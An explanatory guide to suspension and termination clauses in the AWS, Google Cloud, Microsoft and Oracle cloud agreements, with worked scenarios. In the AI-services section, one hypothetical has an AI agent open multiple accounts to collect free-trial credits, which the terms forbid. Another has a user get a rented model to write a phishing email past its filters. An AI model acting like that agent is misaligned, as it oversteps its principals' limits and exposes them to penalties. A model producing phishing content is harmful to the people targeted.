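# Suspension and termination clauses in cloud providers' customer agreements

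## Finding the document that governs

A cloud provider's customer agreement sets out when the provider may suspend or terminate service. Suspension blocks the customer's access while the contract stays in force, and termination ends the contract. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle each publish a standard agreement that includes both powers, and it binds every customer who has not negotiated other terms.

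The industry calls these companies hyperscale providers because they run data centres on a scale that almost none of their customers could build. They rent out virtual machines (shares of a physical server that each work like a separate computer), storage, databases, security tools and, increasingly, AI models. Microsoft lists more than 200 Azure products. A company can run its website, payroll and backups on these services without owning a server.

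The AWS Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, requires an account with a valid email address and means of payment before anyone may use AWS's services (AWS, 2026). Google requires an account too. Customers reach their machines and data through this account, so blocking it cuts off the website, the database and any backups kept there. Providers don't have to block the whole account, and AWS reserves the right to suspend "any portion or all" of its services.

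### The layers, and which one wins

A cloud contract consists of several documents, most of them behind links. The main agreement covers payment, liability, suspension and termination. Beneath it, an acceptable-use policy (AUP) lists forbidden uses, and service terms set rules for particular products. A data processing addendum covers how the provider handles the customer's data, and a service level agreement (SLA) covers promised availability and the credits a customer gets when the provider misses it. An order form states what one customer buys, for how long and at what price. Some customers also sign a negotiated addendum that changes the standard text for them alone. Oracle describes its contract as the agreement, order documents and service policy combined.

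When two documents conflict, the higher-ranked one governs. In section 11.2, AWS ranks its main agreement above its policies, including the AUP, except for the Service Terms, which take precedence over the main agreement. Google Cloud (2025) instead ranks its service-specific terms below the main agreement. Section 14.16 of its terms of 13 October 2025 puts the data processing addendum first, then any order form, then the main agreement, and last the "URL Terms", Google's name for the linked documents, which include the AUP, the SLAs and the service-specific terms.

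Suppose the main agreement requires the provider to warn customers before cutting off service, but the terms for one product allow a cutoff without warning. At AWS, the product's terms would take precedence and the customer would not be entitled to a warning, while a Google customer would still be entitled to one.

Microsoft and Oracle both put data protection terms first in the order of precedence among their contract documents. The order below comes from a UK copy of Microsoft's Customer Agreement from about 2023–24 and from Oracle's Cloud Services Agreement of June 2023 (Oracle, 2023).

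| Standard agreement | Order of precedence, highest first |
|---|---|
| AWS, June 2026 | Service Terms; main agreement; AUP and other policies |
| Google Cloud, October 2025 | Data processing addendum; order form; main agreement; AUP, service-specific terms and SLAs |
| Microsoft Customer Agreement, about 2023–24 | Data protection addendum; general terms; Product Terms; SLA; extra terms shown with an order |
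| Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement, March 2019 | Main agreement; Online Services Terms; offer details; other documents |
| Oracle, June 2023 | Data processing agreement (unless the order expressly provides otherwise); order; main agreement |

A document's rank matters only when two documents contradict each other. A low-ranked document can still add duties, and under Google's main agreement, a breach of the service-specific terms is a ground for suspension. A low rank is therefore not a reason to skip the acceptable use policy (AUP).

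An order can also include its own ranking of the contract documents. Oracle's *Professional Services Ordering Document* (2023), which the UK government published, puts the order's exhibits first, then the order, then Oracle's policies, and the master agreement last. Oracle's policies therefore outrank the contract that the parties would probably consider the main one.

Under Microsoft's terms, a signed addendum takes precedence over whatever it changes. Google accepts an amendment only if both sides sign it and it expressly states that it amends the agreement. The Service Terms that AWS (2026) updated on 11 May apply under the Customer Agreement "or other agreement with us", which includes negotiated contracts. In wording that suppliers gave to UK government buyers, AWS (2022) also let the Service Terms override such an agreement wherever the two conflict. A customer that has negotiated better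 suspension terms should therefore make sure its contract gives them priority over the Service Terms. Conditions printed on a purchase order will not achieve this, because AWS, Microsoft and Oracle all reject them in advance.

### The legal terms

Suspension is a temporary block on some or all services while the contract continues. For example, if a customer misses a payment, AWS might shut off the customer's servers until the payment arrives. Because the contract is still in force, the customer owes any fees AWS bills for that period.

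Termination for convenience means ending the contract without giving a reason, usually after a notice period. Google may end a Google Cloud Platform customer's agreement on 30 days' written notice, even if the customer has done nothing wrong.

A material breach is a breach serious enough to entitle the other side to end the contract. AWS and Google use the phrase without defining it, so the parties can dispute whether a particular breach is material. Microsoft's agreement gives one clear example, which is a customer's failure to pay Microsoft's local sales company by the due date.

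The cure period is the time a party has to fix a breach before the other party may act on it. If AWS gives notice of a material breach on 1 March, the customer ordinarily has 30 days to fix it.

Termination for cause means ending the contract because of a breach or another ground that the contract names. In the same example, AWS may terminate for cause if the breach has not been fixed by the end of the 30 days.

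### Which contract applies

The default is a click. AWS's agreement takes effect when the customer presses "I Accept" or first uses a service, whichever comes earlier, so a company can be under contract because an engineer opened an account on a Friday afternoon. (Anyone who accepts for a company confirms to AWS that they have authority to do so.)

A signed contract replaces the click-through terms, but perhaps not for every account in the company. A signed "offline variant" of Google's terms overrides the online version for services under the same account. A second account that a subsidiary opened with a credit card may well still be on the public terms, so the company has to check each account separately.

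The terms also depend on the customer's location. The country of an AWS account determines which local AWS company the customer contracts with and which law governs the agreement. Washington State law applies to contracts with the American company, and Luxembourg law applies for most of Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Since 1 June 2026, every customer in Mexico has contracted with a Mexican AWS company under Mexican law. In AWS's Beijing region, customers contract with a separate firm, Beijing Sinnet Technology, which has its own customer agreement and service terms (Sinnet, 2026). Google Cloud's *Regional Modifications* replace clauses according to the customer's billing address. The Oracle text in the table above is the Bahamas version.

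A customer who buys through a reseller usually has a contract with the reseller in addition to the provider's own terms. Google applies its terms to customers of independent resellers, with some modifications and exemptions. In undated licence terms for resale customers, AWS allows only uses that both those terms and the reseller's agreement permit. Microsoft's resellers set the price and collect payment, but the customer also accepts the Microsoft Customer Agreement. In an NHS order, the British reseller Trustmarque replaced its own standard terms but left the Microsoft agreement in force. The customer therefore has to read both agreements, because either the reseller or the provider might cut it off.

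Microsoft's governing agreement is the hardest of the four to identify, because Azure customers have signed up under different agreements. Many newer customers are on the Customer Agreement. Large organisations often sign an Enterprise Agreement, a volume contract that usually runs for three years. Others signed up under the Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement, whose public text dates from March 2019.

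The 2019 text may no longer bind that last group. Under its renewal clause, the agreement ends each time the subscription renews, and the terms then shown in Microsoft's portal replace it. The governing text is therefore the one shown in the portal on the last renewal date. Pay-as-you-go subscriptions renew every month. The 2019 text also refers to the "Online Services Terms", which Microsoft (2026) has since folded into its Product Terms.

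Oracle recommends a one-off Cloud Services Agreement for a single transaction and a five-year version for a customer expecting many orders. An agreement with an old version date may still be in use. Oracle's *Cloud Services Agreement* (2025), filed by the city of Santa Ana in a copy dated May 2025, is the June 2023 version in its US public-sector form.

### How the provider changes the terms

A customer also needs the right version of the document, because the provider can change much of it on its own, which lawyers call unilateral amendment.

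AWS keeps the widest power to change its terms. Under section 10, it may change the agreement or its policies at any time by posting a new version, which takes effect immediately or, if AWS emails the customer, on the date given in the email. Customers are responsible for checking the website, and they accept the changes by continuing to use the services. AWS promises 30 days' notice of higher fees, 90 days' notice of a worse SLA, and generally 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important function that the customer uses. It makes no such promise for changes to the suspension and termination clauses, except to Australian consumers and small businesses, who get at least 30 days' notice of any change that AWS reasonably considers materially adverse to them.

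Material changes to Google's cloud platform terms generally take effect 30 days after Google posts them, but changes that cover new functions or that the law requires take effect immediately. For Workspace, Google's office software, material changes to the main agreement take effect when the customer's order renews. A platform customer that objects to a change can stop using the service or terminate the agreement, but this is a weak remedy for a business that needs months to move to another provider.

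Microsoft's Customer Agreement seems gentler, since it requires 60 days' notice of changes to the general terms and keeps existing subscriptions on the old terms until renewal. But the renewal rule gives little protection to subscriptions that Microsoft bills in arrears by usage, because they normally last a single billing period. For those subscriptions, the 60 days' notice is the main protection.

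Oracle can't change its main agreement without the customer's written or online acceptance. But it can update the "Service Specifications" by posting them, provided it doesn't materially reduce the performance, functionality, security or availability of the services during the order. These specifications include the hosting policies, which Oracle generally updates twice a year. They also set how long a customer has to collect its data after the contract ends, so changing that period doesn't require the customer's consent.

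Providers use these powers regularly. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated service that compares versions of published terms, lists Google Cloud terms dated February, March, April, June and September 2026. It has since captured another version dated 12 October. It also found AWS terms dated 18 May 2026, two weeks older than the June AWS text.

Most of the changes are minor. According to Google Cloud's change list, the April revision renamed a product and the June revision adjusted a billing definition. Before September, either side had 30 days to cure a material breach. The September revision lets Google terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's breach cannot be cured. Under the 30-day rule for revisions, that change would have reached existing customers in early October unless Google set another date. Someone relying on the October 2025 text would have the wrong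 cure period but the right precedence rule, since neither Google's list nor ConductAtlas reports any change to that rule.

Section numbers also change between versions. Google's definitions were in section 15.19 in October 2024 and in section 14.19 a year later, so a citation to any clause needs the version's date.

### When notice counts as given

Most time limits in these contracts start with a notice, and the provider's notice can take effect before anyone has read it. AWS may give any notice by posting it on its site or by emailing the address on the account. An email counts as received when AWS sends it, "whether or not you actually receive the email". The 30-day cure period runs from receipt, so it starts even if the email goes to the mailbox of an employee who has left.

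Google also treats an email as received when it is sent, and applies the same rule to notices its customers email to it. AWS does not extend the rule to notices from customers, who must use fax, personal delivery, courier, or registered or certified post. A posted letter takes effect three business days after the customer sends it.

Microsoft may give notice by email, through the service's portal or on a website it identifies, and the notice counts from the day Microsoft makes it available. A letter to Microsoft counts only when it arrives. Oracle can post general notices on its portal and send individual ones by email or post, but its June 2023 agreement has no rule on when an email counts as received, so that depends on the governing law.

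Customers who buy Microsoft's online services through a reseller appoint the reseller as their agent for giving and receiving notices, so a warning from Microsoft can be validly delivered before the reseller has passed it on. These customers need a promise from the reseller to forward notices the same day, because the Microsoft agreement doesn't contain one.

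## Reading the suspension clauses and acceptable-use policies

Suspension is usually the fastest action a cloud provider can take against a customer. An online shop that runs on AWS goes offline whether AWS suspends its account or ends the agreement. AWS must give at least 30 days' notice to end the agreement without a reason, but section 4.1 lets it suspend a customer "immediately upon notice".

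The same few questions apply to every suspension clause. What must have happened, and how sure must the provider be of it? Does the customer get a warning and time to fix the problem? How much can the provider block, who pays during the suspension, and does the provider have to restore service afterwards?

The table gives the answers to these questions for the four standard agreements. Microsoft's column draws on both the Microsoft Customer Agreement of about 2023–24 and a February 2025 copy of the Microsoft Product Terms, because each contains a power to suspend. Google's column covers the October 2025 text of the Google Cloud agreement and a ground that Google added in September 2026. Oracle's column comes from section 9.3 of its June 2023 agreement.

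| | AWS | Google | Microsoft | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Security risk; possible harm to systems, liability or fraud; material breach; non-payment; insolvency | AUP violation; need to protect the services or other customers; suspected intrusion; legal duty; breach of section 3.3 or the service-specific terms; late payment; for some payment methods, risk of non-payment | Material breach; AUP violation; risk of breaking trade law | Significant threat to the services or the data in them; illegal act; AUP violation |
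| Standard of belief | "Reasonably determines" | Depends on the ground: from suspicion to an actual breach | Actual breach or violation; reasonable belief for trade law | Belief |
| Prior notice | None; notice comes with the suspension | For AUP violations, with a wide exception | 30 days for material breach, "reasonable notice" for AUP violations; exceptions to both | When practicable and lawful |
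| Time to cure | None | 24 hours for AUP violations, with the same exception | In effect, the notice period | None stated |
| Scope | Any or all services, for the customer or an end user | All or part of the customer's use | A subscription or online service; for AUP violations, only as much as reasonably necessary | Access by the customer or its users |
| Duty to restore | None | Yes, once the problem is resolved | None stated, but the main power lasts only as long as the breach | Reasonable efforts, promptly |
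| Fees meanwhile | Payable if AWS bills them; no SLA credits | No special rule | No special rule | Still payable |
| Access to content | No promise | No promise | No promise | Yes, as it stood on the suspension date |

### How sure the provider must be

AWS must "reasonably determine" that a ground for suspension exists, so it needs facts and a sensible reading of them, which the customer can dispute. An obviously forged complaint would probably not be enough. But three of the four grounds in section 4.1(a) require only that the customer's use of the services "could" harm AWS's systems or another customer's, expose AWS or any third party to liability, or be fraudulent. The fourth requires that the use actually pose a security risk.

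Together, the two phrases set a much lower standard for AWS than "reasonably determine" does alone. AWS only has to reasonably determine that fraud is possible, not that the customer committed it or probably did.

Suppose a restaurant owner complains to AWS that a review on an AWS-hosted website is libellous. AWS can't tell whether the review is accurate, but it can reasonably determine that the review could make somebody liable, and "any third party" seems wide enough to include the reviewer. The clause sets no minimum probability or amount of liability, so read literally, it covers almost every site that hosts other people's words.

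The customer could reply that the parties can't have intended a ground that nearly everyone meets, since it would make the material-breach ground almost redundant. A court might accept this where the risk is remote, but a customer shouldn't count on it. A firmer limit is that the risk must come from the customer's or an end user's use of the services, so bad publicity about the customer is not enough by itself.

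The remaining AWS grounds don't use the word "could". They require AWS to reasonably determine that the customer or an end user is in material breach, that the customer has breached its payment obligations, or that the customer has stopped operating normally or entered bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. The last ground applies even if the customer has paid every bill, although insolvency law may restrict how AWS uses it. A minor violation of the acceptable-use policy is not a material breach, but it will often fit one of the "could" grounds.

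The standard Google must meet depends on its ground for suspension. Under section 4.2 of the Google Cloud terms, Google can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes this is needed to protect its services or other customers, or to comply with the law. It can also suspend if it suspects unauthorised access by a third party. But to suspend for a breach of section 3.3 or the service-specific terms, the customer must actually be in breach. If Google wrongly concludes that a customer has been mining cryptocurrency, this last ground therefore gives it no right to suspend, even if the mistake was reasonable. Google might then rely on its power to protect the services, where a reasonable but mistaken belief would be enough.

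Oracle's clause lets Oracle act on its own belief and doesn't require that belief to be reasonable, though the first ground does require a "significant" threat. Microsoft's main powers apply only if a material breach or an AUP violation has happened, and its belief mostly affects whether it can skip the warning.

### Microsoft's two notice rules

Microsoft's general terms require the longest notice of the four. Microsoft may suspend a subscription during a material breach, but it must normally give 30 days' notice first. It can skip the notice if a charge to the customer's payment method is declined, or if it reasonably believes that only immediate suspension will prevent unauthorised access to customer data or protect the confidentiality, integrity, availability or resilience of Microsoft's systems.

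Under the Product Terms, Microsoft promises only "reasonable notice" before suspending a customer for violating the acceptable-use policy, and it doesn't promise even that if it "believes an immediate suspension is required". The belief doesn't have to be reasonable, and the clause doesn't list the emergencies that would justify immediate suspension.

Oddly, a customer in material breach can therefore expect 30 days, while one with a minor AUP violation might get two days or none. If the violation is also a material breach, both rules apply. The customer can then argue that the 30 days should apply because the general terms outrank the Product Terms in a conflict. Microsoft can answer that there is no conflict, because the Product Terms create a separate power "without limiting" its other remedies. The wording supports either reading, so a large customer would do well to settle the point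 in a signed amendment.

Under a separate trade-law rule, Microsoft may suspend or terminate the agreement to the extent that it reasonably believes performance would break export or sanctions law, or put Microsoft at risk of penalties. The clause contains no notice period. Under another rule, Microsoft may suspend discounted academic, government and nonprofit products if the customer turns out not to qualify for them.

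Customers on an older contract, the Microsoft Cloud Agreement, may have weaker protection. In the copy that the reseller Summit 7 publishes, Microsoft may suspend a service during a violation of the acceptable-use policy or when the customer fails to respond to a claim of infringement. Microsoft promises notice "when reasonable", and the clause has no 30-day rule.

### Google's 24 hours, and the exception

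Section 4.1 of the Google Cloud terms appears to give customers a real cure period. If Google becomes aware that a customer or end user is violating the AUP, it notifies the customer and asks for a correction. Google may suspend only if the customer fails to correct the violation within 24 hours of that request.

Twenty-four hours is short, and the clause makes no allowance for weekends or holidays. The period runs from Google's request, so if Google sends the email at 9 p.m. on a Friday, the customer has until 9 p.m. on Saturday.

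The larger problem is section 4.2, which starts with the words "Notwithstanding Section 4.1" and so overrides the 24-hour rule. Take a company whose marketing team sends unsolicited mass email from Google's servers:

1. The AUP forbids spam, so under section 4.1 the company has 24 hours to stop.
2. Section 3.3(d)(ii) also forbids the customer to use the services in violation of the AUP, so the spam breaches section 3.3 as well.
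3. Section 4.2(d) lets Google suspend immediately when the customer is in breach of section 3.3.

Google can therefore treat any AUP violation by the customer itself as a ground for immediate suspension. In practice, Google can choose whether to grant the 24 hours.

Section 4.2 expressly takes precedence over section 4.1, which makes it hard for a customer to argue that the specific rule for AUP violations in section 4.1 should prevail over the general rule for breaches in section 4.2(d). The customer still has a respectable argument against reading section 4.2(d) to cover every AUP violation, because section 4.1 would then appear to do nothing, and courts generally try to give every clause of a contract some effect.

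Section 4.1 probably still has some effect where an end user is at fault. Under section 3.3 the customer must not "allow" end users to violate the AUP. A customer that didn't know about an end user's spam, and had taken sensible steps to prevent it, has arguably not allowed it. In that case the customer hasn't breached section 3.3, so the 24-hour period applies instead of section 4.2(d). The argument is weaker once Google has told the customer about the spam, because a customer that then leaves it running looks very much like it is allowing it.

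A Google help page on suspended projects says project owners must fix a violation "immediately" and doesn't mention the 24 hours allowed by section 4.1. The contract governs, but the page may be a better guide to what Google's compliance staff expect.

The clauses behind this exception appear to have survived the 2026 changes. ConductAtlas's *Services must not violate AUP* (2026) quotes the ban in section 3.3 from a version captured on 11 September. ConductAtlas's summary of the version dated 12 October still includes the 24-hour rule, and neither ConductAtlas nor Google Cloud's change list lists an amendment to section 4.2 since October 2025.

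### Late payment, and payment that might be late

Every provider except Oracle either lists a payment problem as grounds for suspension or treats one as a breach that leads to suspension. The details differ enough to matter to a finance department.

AWS may suspend a customer for any breach of the payment obligations, even an immaterial one, and without a grace period. It also requires payment "without setoff or counterclaim", so a customer who withholds part of a bill because the amount looks wrong is in breach. It is safer to pay first and dispute the bill afterwards.

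Google Cloud may suspend for any late payment too, but an amount doesn't count as late if the customer disputed it in good faith before the due date.

Microsoft's notice period for suspending non-paying customers depends on how they pay. If a card charge fails, for example because the card has expired, Microsoft can suspend without the usual 30 days' notice. A customer that pays by invoice gets that notice. If Microsoft's local sales company issues an invoice on 1 March, payment is due by 31 March. Microsoft can give notice of suspension on 1 April and suspend on 1 May.

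Section 9.3 of Oracle's agreement doesn't list non-payment as a ground for suspension. Oracle can still treat an unpaid bill as a breach of contract, which its termination clause covers.

In September 2026 Google extended its grounds for suspension beyond late payment, so some customers can now lose service without having missed a bill. According to the comparison of versions by ConductAtlas (2026), Google may suspend all or part of a customer's use if it "reasonably determines that Customer poses a risk of non-payment". This applies only to customers who use a "Delayed Authorization Form of Payment", a method such as a bank transfer where the authorisation comes after the customer starts the payment.

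The new ground has no notice period, and Google doesn't define the risk. Google must base its view on "objective criteria and Google's policies" when it takes a milder step, such as billing more often or requiring the customer to buy credits in advance, but the sentence on suspension doesn't repeat that condition. A customer that pays by bank transfer could avoid the new ground by switching to a card, if Google accepts cards for bills as large as the customer's.

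### How much goes dark, and for how long

AWS and Google may each suspend all or part of a customer's service, and neither has to limit the suspension to what is needed to solve the problem. The Microsoft Product Terms allow suspension for an AUP violation "only to the extent reasonably necessary". If one of a customer's virtual machines is sending spam and Microsoft shuts off the payroll database as well, the customer could cite those words to object.

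At Google, how far a suspension spreads depends on whether it applies to a project or a billing account. Google groups a customer's machines, databases and storage into projects. When it suspends a project, it shuts down everything running there and users lose access to it. When it suspends a billing account because of a missed payment, suspected fraud or a violation of its terms, every resource attached to that account stops. A company can put its riskiest activity, such as hosting files for strangers, in a separate project to protect the rest from a project suspension. This doesn't protect them from a billing suspension if all the projects share one billing account.

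Google also suspends a Google Cloud project if it disables the account of the project's only owner. A second active owner prevents the suspension, and Google recommends having one.

Google and Oracle both promise to restore service. Under section 4.1 of Google's agreement, a suspension for an AUP violation can last only until the customer corrects the violation. Google "will lift" a section 4.2 suspension once the circumstances behind it have been resolved. If the customer asks, Google must explain the basis for the suspension as soon as reasonably possible, unless the law forbids it. A suspended customer should ask in writing straight away, because it needs the answer to know what to fix. Oracle promises reasonable efforts to restore the services promptly after Oracle itself decides that the issue has been resolved.

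The Microsoft Customer Agreement has no sentence on restoring service. But its main suspension power applies only "during any period of material breach", so Microsoft loses the right to keep the subscription suspended once the breach ends.

Section 4 of the AWS agreement is headed "Temporary Suspension", but it sets no maximum length for a suspension and does not require AWS to give reasons or restore service. If the problem remains after 30 days, AWS may terminate the agreement. A customer that has fixed the problem can argue that AWS no longer has a ground for the suspension. This is probably right, but the argument relies on inference rather than an express term.

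AWS's billing rule gives suspended customers an odd incentive not to return. Storage charges continue during a suspension, even though nobody can reach the stored files. Under section 3.1, AWS may choose not to bill for the time after suspension "unless your account is reinstated". A customer that gets its account back may therefore be billed for weeks in which it couldn't use the service, while one that never returns may not be. Neither customer gets service credits for the suspension.

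Oracle also expects payment during a suspension, but it is the only one of the four providers that promises customers access to their content as it existed on the day of the suspension. For many businesses, this is the most valuable promise in the four clauses. A retailer that can copy its product catalogue and customer records can start rebuilding elsewhere the same day, while one on AWS, Google or Azure would have to wait unless it had an outside backup.

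### What the acceptable-use policies forbid

The four AUPs overlap heavily, and all forbid illegal use, violations of other people's rights, and spam. The AWS AUP of July 2021 is short, and its other entries forbid fraud, encouraging violence or terrorism, child sexual exploitation, and attacks on computers or networks.

The Google AUP, in a copy from October 2026, lists more kinds of prohibited conduct, including phishing, pyramid schemes, malware and explicit images of people who haven't consented. It also forbids testing or reverse-engineering Google's services to find limitations or vulnerabilities, unless the agreement expressly permits it. A security team testing its own website on Google Cloud should check that the test doesn't reach Google's underlying systems.

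Microsoft bans uses that could harm the service or impair anyone else's use of it. It also restricts applications where a service failure could kill or seriously injure someone, or cause severe physical or environmental damage. These applications must follow separate high-risk rules, and the customer must design them to keep people safe when the service fails. This restriction matters more to a hospital or a power company than the entries on spam and malware.

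Oracle puts its AUP inside the main agreement, in section 1.3, and restricts speech more than the other providers do. It bars customers from publishing material that is false, defamatory, harassing or obscene, and from promoting bigotry or hatred. The ban on false material is striking in a contract for computing infrastructure, since any news site eventually publishes something false. Oracle also forbids benchmarking its services.

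The rules on cryptocurrency mining show why a customer has to read more than the acceptable-use policy (AUP). Google's AUP doesn't mention mining, but section 3.3 of its main terms bans it. A breach of that section allows immediate suspension, and the 24-hour rule doesn't apply. Microsoft's February 2025 AUP permits mining with prior written approval, while another version bans it outright and adds bans on scraping data from a service and replicating a product's functions. A customer with written approval to mine would want to know which version applies to its subscription.

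Many of these entries depend on judgement, such as whether an article is defamatory or an email campaign is "unsolicited", and the provider decides first. None of the four suspension clauses requires an independent review or a hearing before suspension. Google Cloud may investigate a potential AUP violation by reviewing the customer's applications, data and projects. Google's suspension email links to an appeal, but the workloads have stopped by then. A court could later hold that the provider misread its own policy.

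### Answering for end users

An end user is anyone the customer lets use the service or access content on it, such as an employee, a shopper or a forum member. All four providers hold the customer responsible for what end users do.

AWS has the strictest wording on customers' responsibility for their end users. Under Section 2.5, if a customer permits, assists or facilitates someone else's action in connection with the services, AWS treats that action as the customer's own. A customer that learns of an end user's violation must suspend that person's access immediately. Section 2.1 makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, authorised or not, except to the extent that AWS's breach caused it.

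The Microsoft Customer Agreement makes the customer responsible for any end-user activity that breaks the agreement, and Oracle also holds the customer responsible for its users' compliance. An Azure subscription agreement adds that the customer "will ensure" end users comply with the acceptable-use policy. No customer with a million users can guarantee that all of them will comply, so a single violation can put even a careful company in breach.

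Google has extra rules for companies that use its cloud platform mainly to host other people's content or run a marketplace. Since February 2023, section 3.6 of the Google Cloud terms has required them to publish a policy on prohibited content, maintain a public channel for complaints and a monitored one for Google, and act promptly on the notices they receive. In a dispute, a host that can show a written policy and a record of quick removals is in a better position to say that it didn't "allow" the violation, which is the test in section 3.3.

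For such a host, staffing the abuse mailbox is a contract issue, because Google's 24-hour period can easily pass between Friday evening and Monday morning.

### The added rules for AI services

Customers who rent AI models from these providers have to follow a second set of rules, which the provider can usually enforce with less evidence.

In the copy of the Google service-specific terms from July 2026, the Prohibited Use Policy for generative AI forms part of the AUP. Google may update that policy from time to time. The same terms forbid customers to:

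- use an AI service or its output to develop a similar or competing product;
- use the output to create or improve models similar to Google's;
- reverse-engineer a model, for example with prompts meant to reveal its training data;
- build generative AI into a website or app that people under 18 are likely to use;
- use generative AI for clinical purposes.

Google may suspend or terminate the AI service immediately for "any suspected violation" of the first four, without having to show a breach or even a reasonable belief in one. The ban on clinical use isn't one of those four, but Google classes it as one of the "Restrictions" under the main agreement, so an actual breach of it also allows immediate suspension.

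A customer might argue that the AI terms conflict with section 4.2(d) of the main agreement, which requires an actual breach of the service-specific terms, and that the main agreement takes precedence. Google would probably answer that the AI terms add a narrower power over one type of service without contradicting the main agreement. That seems the better reading. It also benefits the customer, because Google can suspend only the AI service on suspicion and still needs one of the ordinary grounds to suspend the servers and databases.

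The ban on competing products matters most to software companies, since "similar or competing" could describe many AI products. Google makes an exception for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI, as long as the customer doesn't use a model that Google trained. A start-up that trains its own model there is outside the ban, but the ban may apply if it builds the same product on Gemini.

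Under section 4.3 of the Google Cloud terms, added in October 2024, Google uses automated safety tools to detect abuse of its generative AI services. Normally, Google doesn't store prompts outside the customer's account for longer than it needs to produce the output, unless the customer agrees. If the tools detect potential abuse, however, Google may log the prompts solely to review whether a violation has occurred. A law firm summarising evidence in a criminal case might trigger the tools with lawful work, and Google could then keep and examine those prompts.

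Microsoft requires customers of its generative AI services to follow both the AUP and the Azure OpenAI Code of Conduct. It may limit access if it has "a reasonable basis to believe" that the output, or the customer's use of it, violates either document. This is a higher standard than Google's, which requires only suspicion, but Microsoft doesn't promise notice in this clause. Microsoft may also temporarily slow a customer's access because of "excessive use", which it doesn't define there.

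AWS adds a Responsible AI Policy to its AUP, which forbids deliberate disinformation, impersonation without consent and attempts to bypass a model's safety filters, among other things. The AUP in Oracle's June 2023 agreement has no separate AI rules, so its general bans on illegal, harassing or false material apply to AI use instead.

Google defines AI agents as AI systems that carry out tasks for the customer, with or without supervision, and makes the customer "solely responsible" for their actions. Its acceptable-use policy also applies to them. According to ConductAtlas, Google's terms dated 12 October 2026 extended the restrictions in section 3.3 to the use of AI agents.

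Suppose a company tells an agent to run a large calculation as cheaply as possible, and the agent opens several new accounts to collect the free trial credit on each. Section 3.3 forbids using multiple accounts to avoid fees, so Google may suspend immediately. The company can't defend itself by saying that nobody told the agent to do this.

### A stolen key

A developer at a small software company accidentally publishes an access key, the secret code that lets a program control the company's cloud account. An attacker finds the key within minutes, starts 200 virtual machines and uses them to flood the website of a bank that is not a customer of the company's cloud provider.

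On AWS, the attack "poses a security risk" to a third party, so AWS may suspend the whole account at once. AWS may do this even though the company is also a victim, because the company is responsible for unauthorised activity on its account. The company may have to pay for the attacker's 200 machines, and AWS makes no contractual promise to restore service by a particular date.

Google's best ground for suspension is suspected unauthorised access by a third party, which needs no warning. Its power to protect the services fits less well, because the clause covers Google's infrastructure, its customers and their end users, and the bank is none of these. The AUP ground is also a poor fit, since the company didn't "allow" the attack. The choice of ground makes little difference on the first night, but relying on suspected access helps the company later. Google must lift the suspension when the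 circumstances have been resolved, which for suspected access should mean that the company has cancelled the key, deleted the attacker's machines and checked for other ways in.

Under Microsoft's general terms, the company would be entitled to 30 days' notice unless an exception applies. An attack on an outside bank doesn't obviously threaten Microsoft's systems, but a stolen key may well expose customer data, and Microsoft can suspend immediately to prevent that. Microsoft could more easily rely on the Product Terms, which forbid attempts to disrupt any network or service and let it skip the notice if it believes it must act at once. Microsoft should then block only what is reasonably necessary. That would certainly include the 200 machines, but the company could argue that its accounting system should stay up.

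Oracle could justify suspension by citing a significant threat to the data in its services or a violation of its acceptable-use policy. The ground for illegal acts is less certain, because it covers acts by the customer or its users, and an outside attacker is neither. Oracle would have to give advance notice only if practicable, which is unlikely during an attack. The customer could still retrieve its content as it stood on the suspension date, including any changes the attacker had made.

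### A forbidden output

Suppose a company runs a homework-help app on a model it rents from its cloud provider. One user gets the model to write an email that imitates a bank and asks for the recipient's password, and the company's filters miss it.

The company has a problem under all four contracts, although it only supplied the app. AWS can suspend immediately on the ground that the use "could be fraudulent". It may suspend the end user alone, but only the company is likely to know which user wrote the prompt. The company must cut that user off as soon as it learns of the violation. If it does so before AWS acts, it can argue that the risk has gone.

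If Microsoft has a reasonable basis to believe that the output violates the AUP or the Code of Conduct, it may limit the company's access to the AI service, whatever the company intended. If it goes further and suspends for an AUP violation, it must give reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately. One phishing email in an app with thousands of pupils seems to warrant notice.

Google's automated tools might catch the email first, and a reviewer could then read the logged prompts. Phishing violates the AUP, but an end user committed the violation and the company didn't allow it, so the 24 hours should apply. The company blocks the user, tightens its filter and tells Google within that time.

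But this is a homework app, so people under 18 are likely to use it, and Google bans generative AI in such apps. Reviewing one bad email could therefore lead Google to discover a violation involving the entire product. Google may suspend or terminate the AI service for that violation on suspicion and without the 24 hours. To fix it, the company would have to keep minors out of the app or find another model, because blocking a user wouldn't be enough.

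Oracle would probably treat the email as unlawful use, which its AUP forbids customers to "cause or permit". If Oracle believes a violation has occurred, it may remove the material or suspend access. It gives advance notice where practicable but sets no fixed period for the customer to fix the violation. The customer would argue that it never permitted the email, and its best evidence would be its terms of use, its filter settings and the time at which it blocked the account.

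## Reading the termination clauses

Once a provider terminates, the customer loses any claim to have the service restored. The four standard agreements differ more on termination than on suspension. AWS may end its agreement with any customer on 30 days' notice, while Oracle can end an order early only for cause.

The table draws on the AWS agreement of June 2026, Google's October 2025 text with one change from September 2026, the Microsoft Customer Agreement of about 2023–24 and Oracle's agreement of June 2023. Oracle (2026) still links to that 2023 version in its July terms for Universal Credits, which are spending commitments for its cloud.

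| | AWS | Google | Microsoft | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reason | At least 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice, for the cloud platform and its support only | 60 days' notice; subscriptions run to the end of their term | No right during an order |
| Customer's material breach | 30 days to cure | 30 days to cure, or none if Google reasonably determines that the breach is incurable | 30 days to cure | 30 days to cure; Oracle may extend this except for unpaid fees |
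| Ground for suspension | Immediately if the problem can't be remedied; otherwise after 30 days of suspension | No separate right | No separate right | No separate right |
| Law and government | Immediately, to comply with the law or a government request | Immediately, on a reasonable belief that a service would break the law or the customer has broken bribery or export law | No notice period, for certain government requirements or a trade-law risk | After more than 30 days of a government restriction that prevents performance |
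| Supplier or infringement problem | Immediately if a technology partner leaves; part or all of the agreement after an infringement claim | Affected services | Affected licence | Affected services or order, on 30 days' notice |
| Refund of prepaid fees | None in the termination clause | After an infringement problem | After a government requirement or an infringement claim | After an infringement problem |

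### Ending the contract without a reason

Under section 5.2(a), AWS may terminate "for any reason". It must give at least 30 days' notice, but it doesn't have to explain the decision, and the customer can't prevent termination by fixing a problem. The customer can leave without the 30-day wait by giving notice and closing its account.

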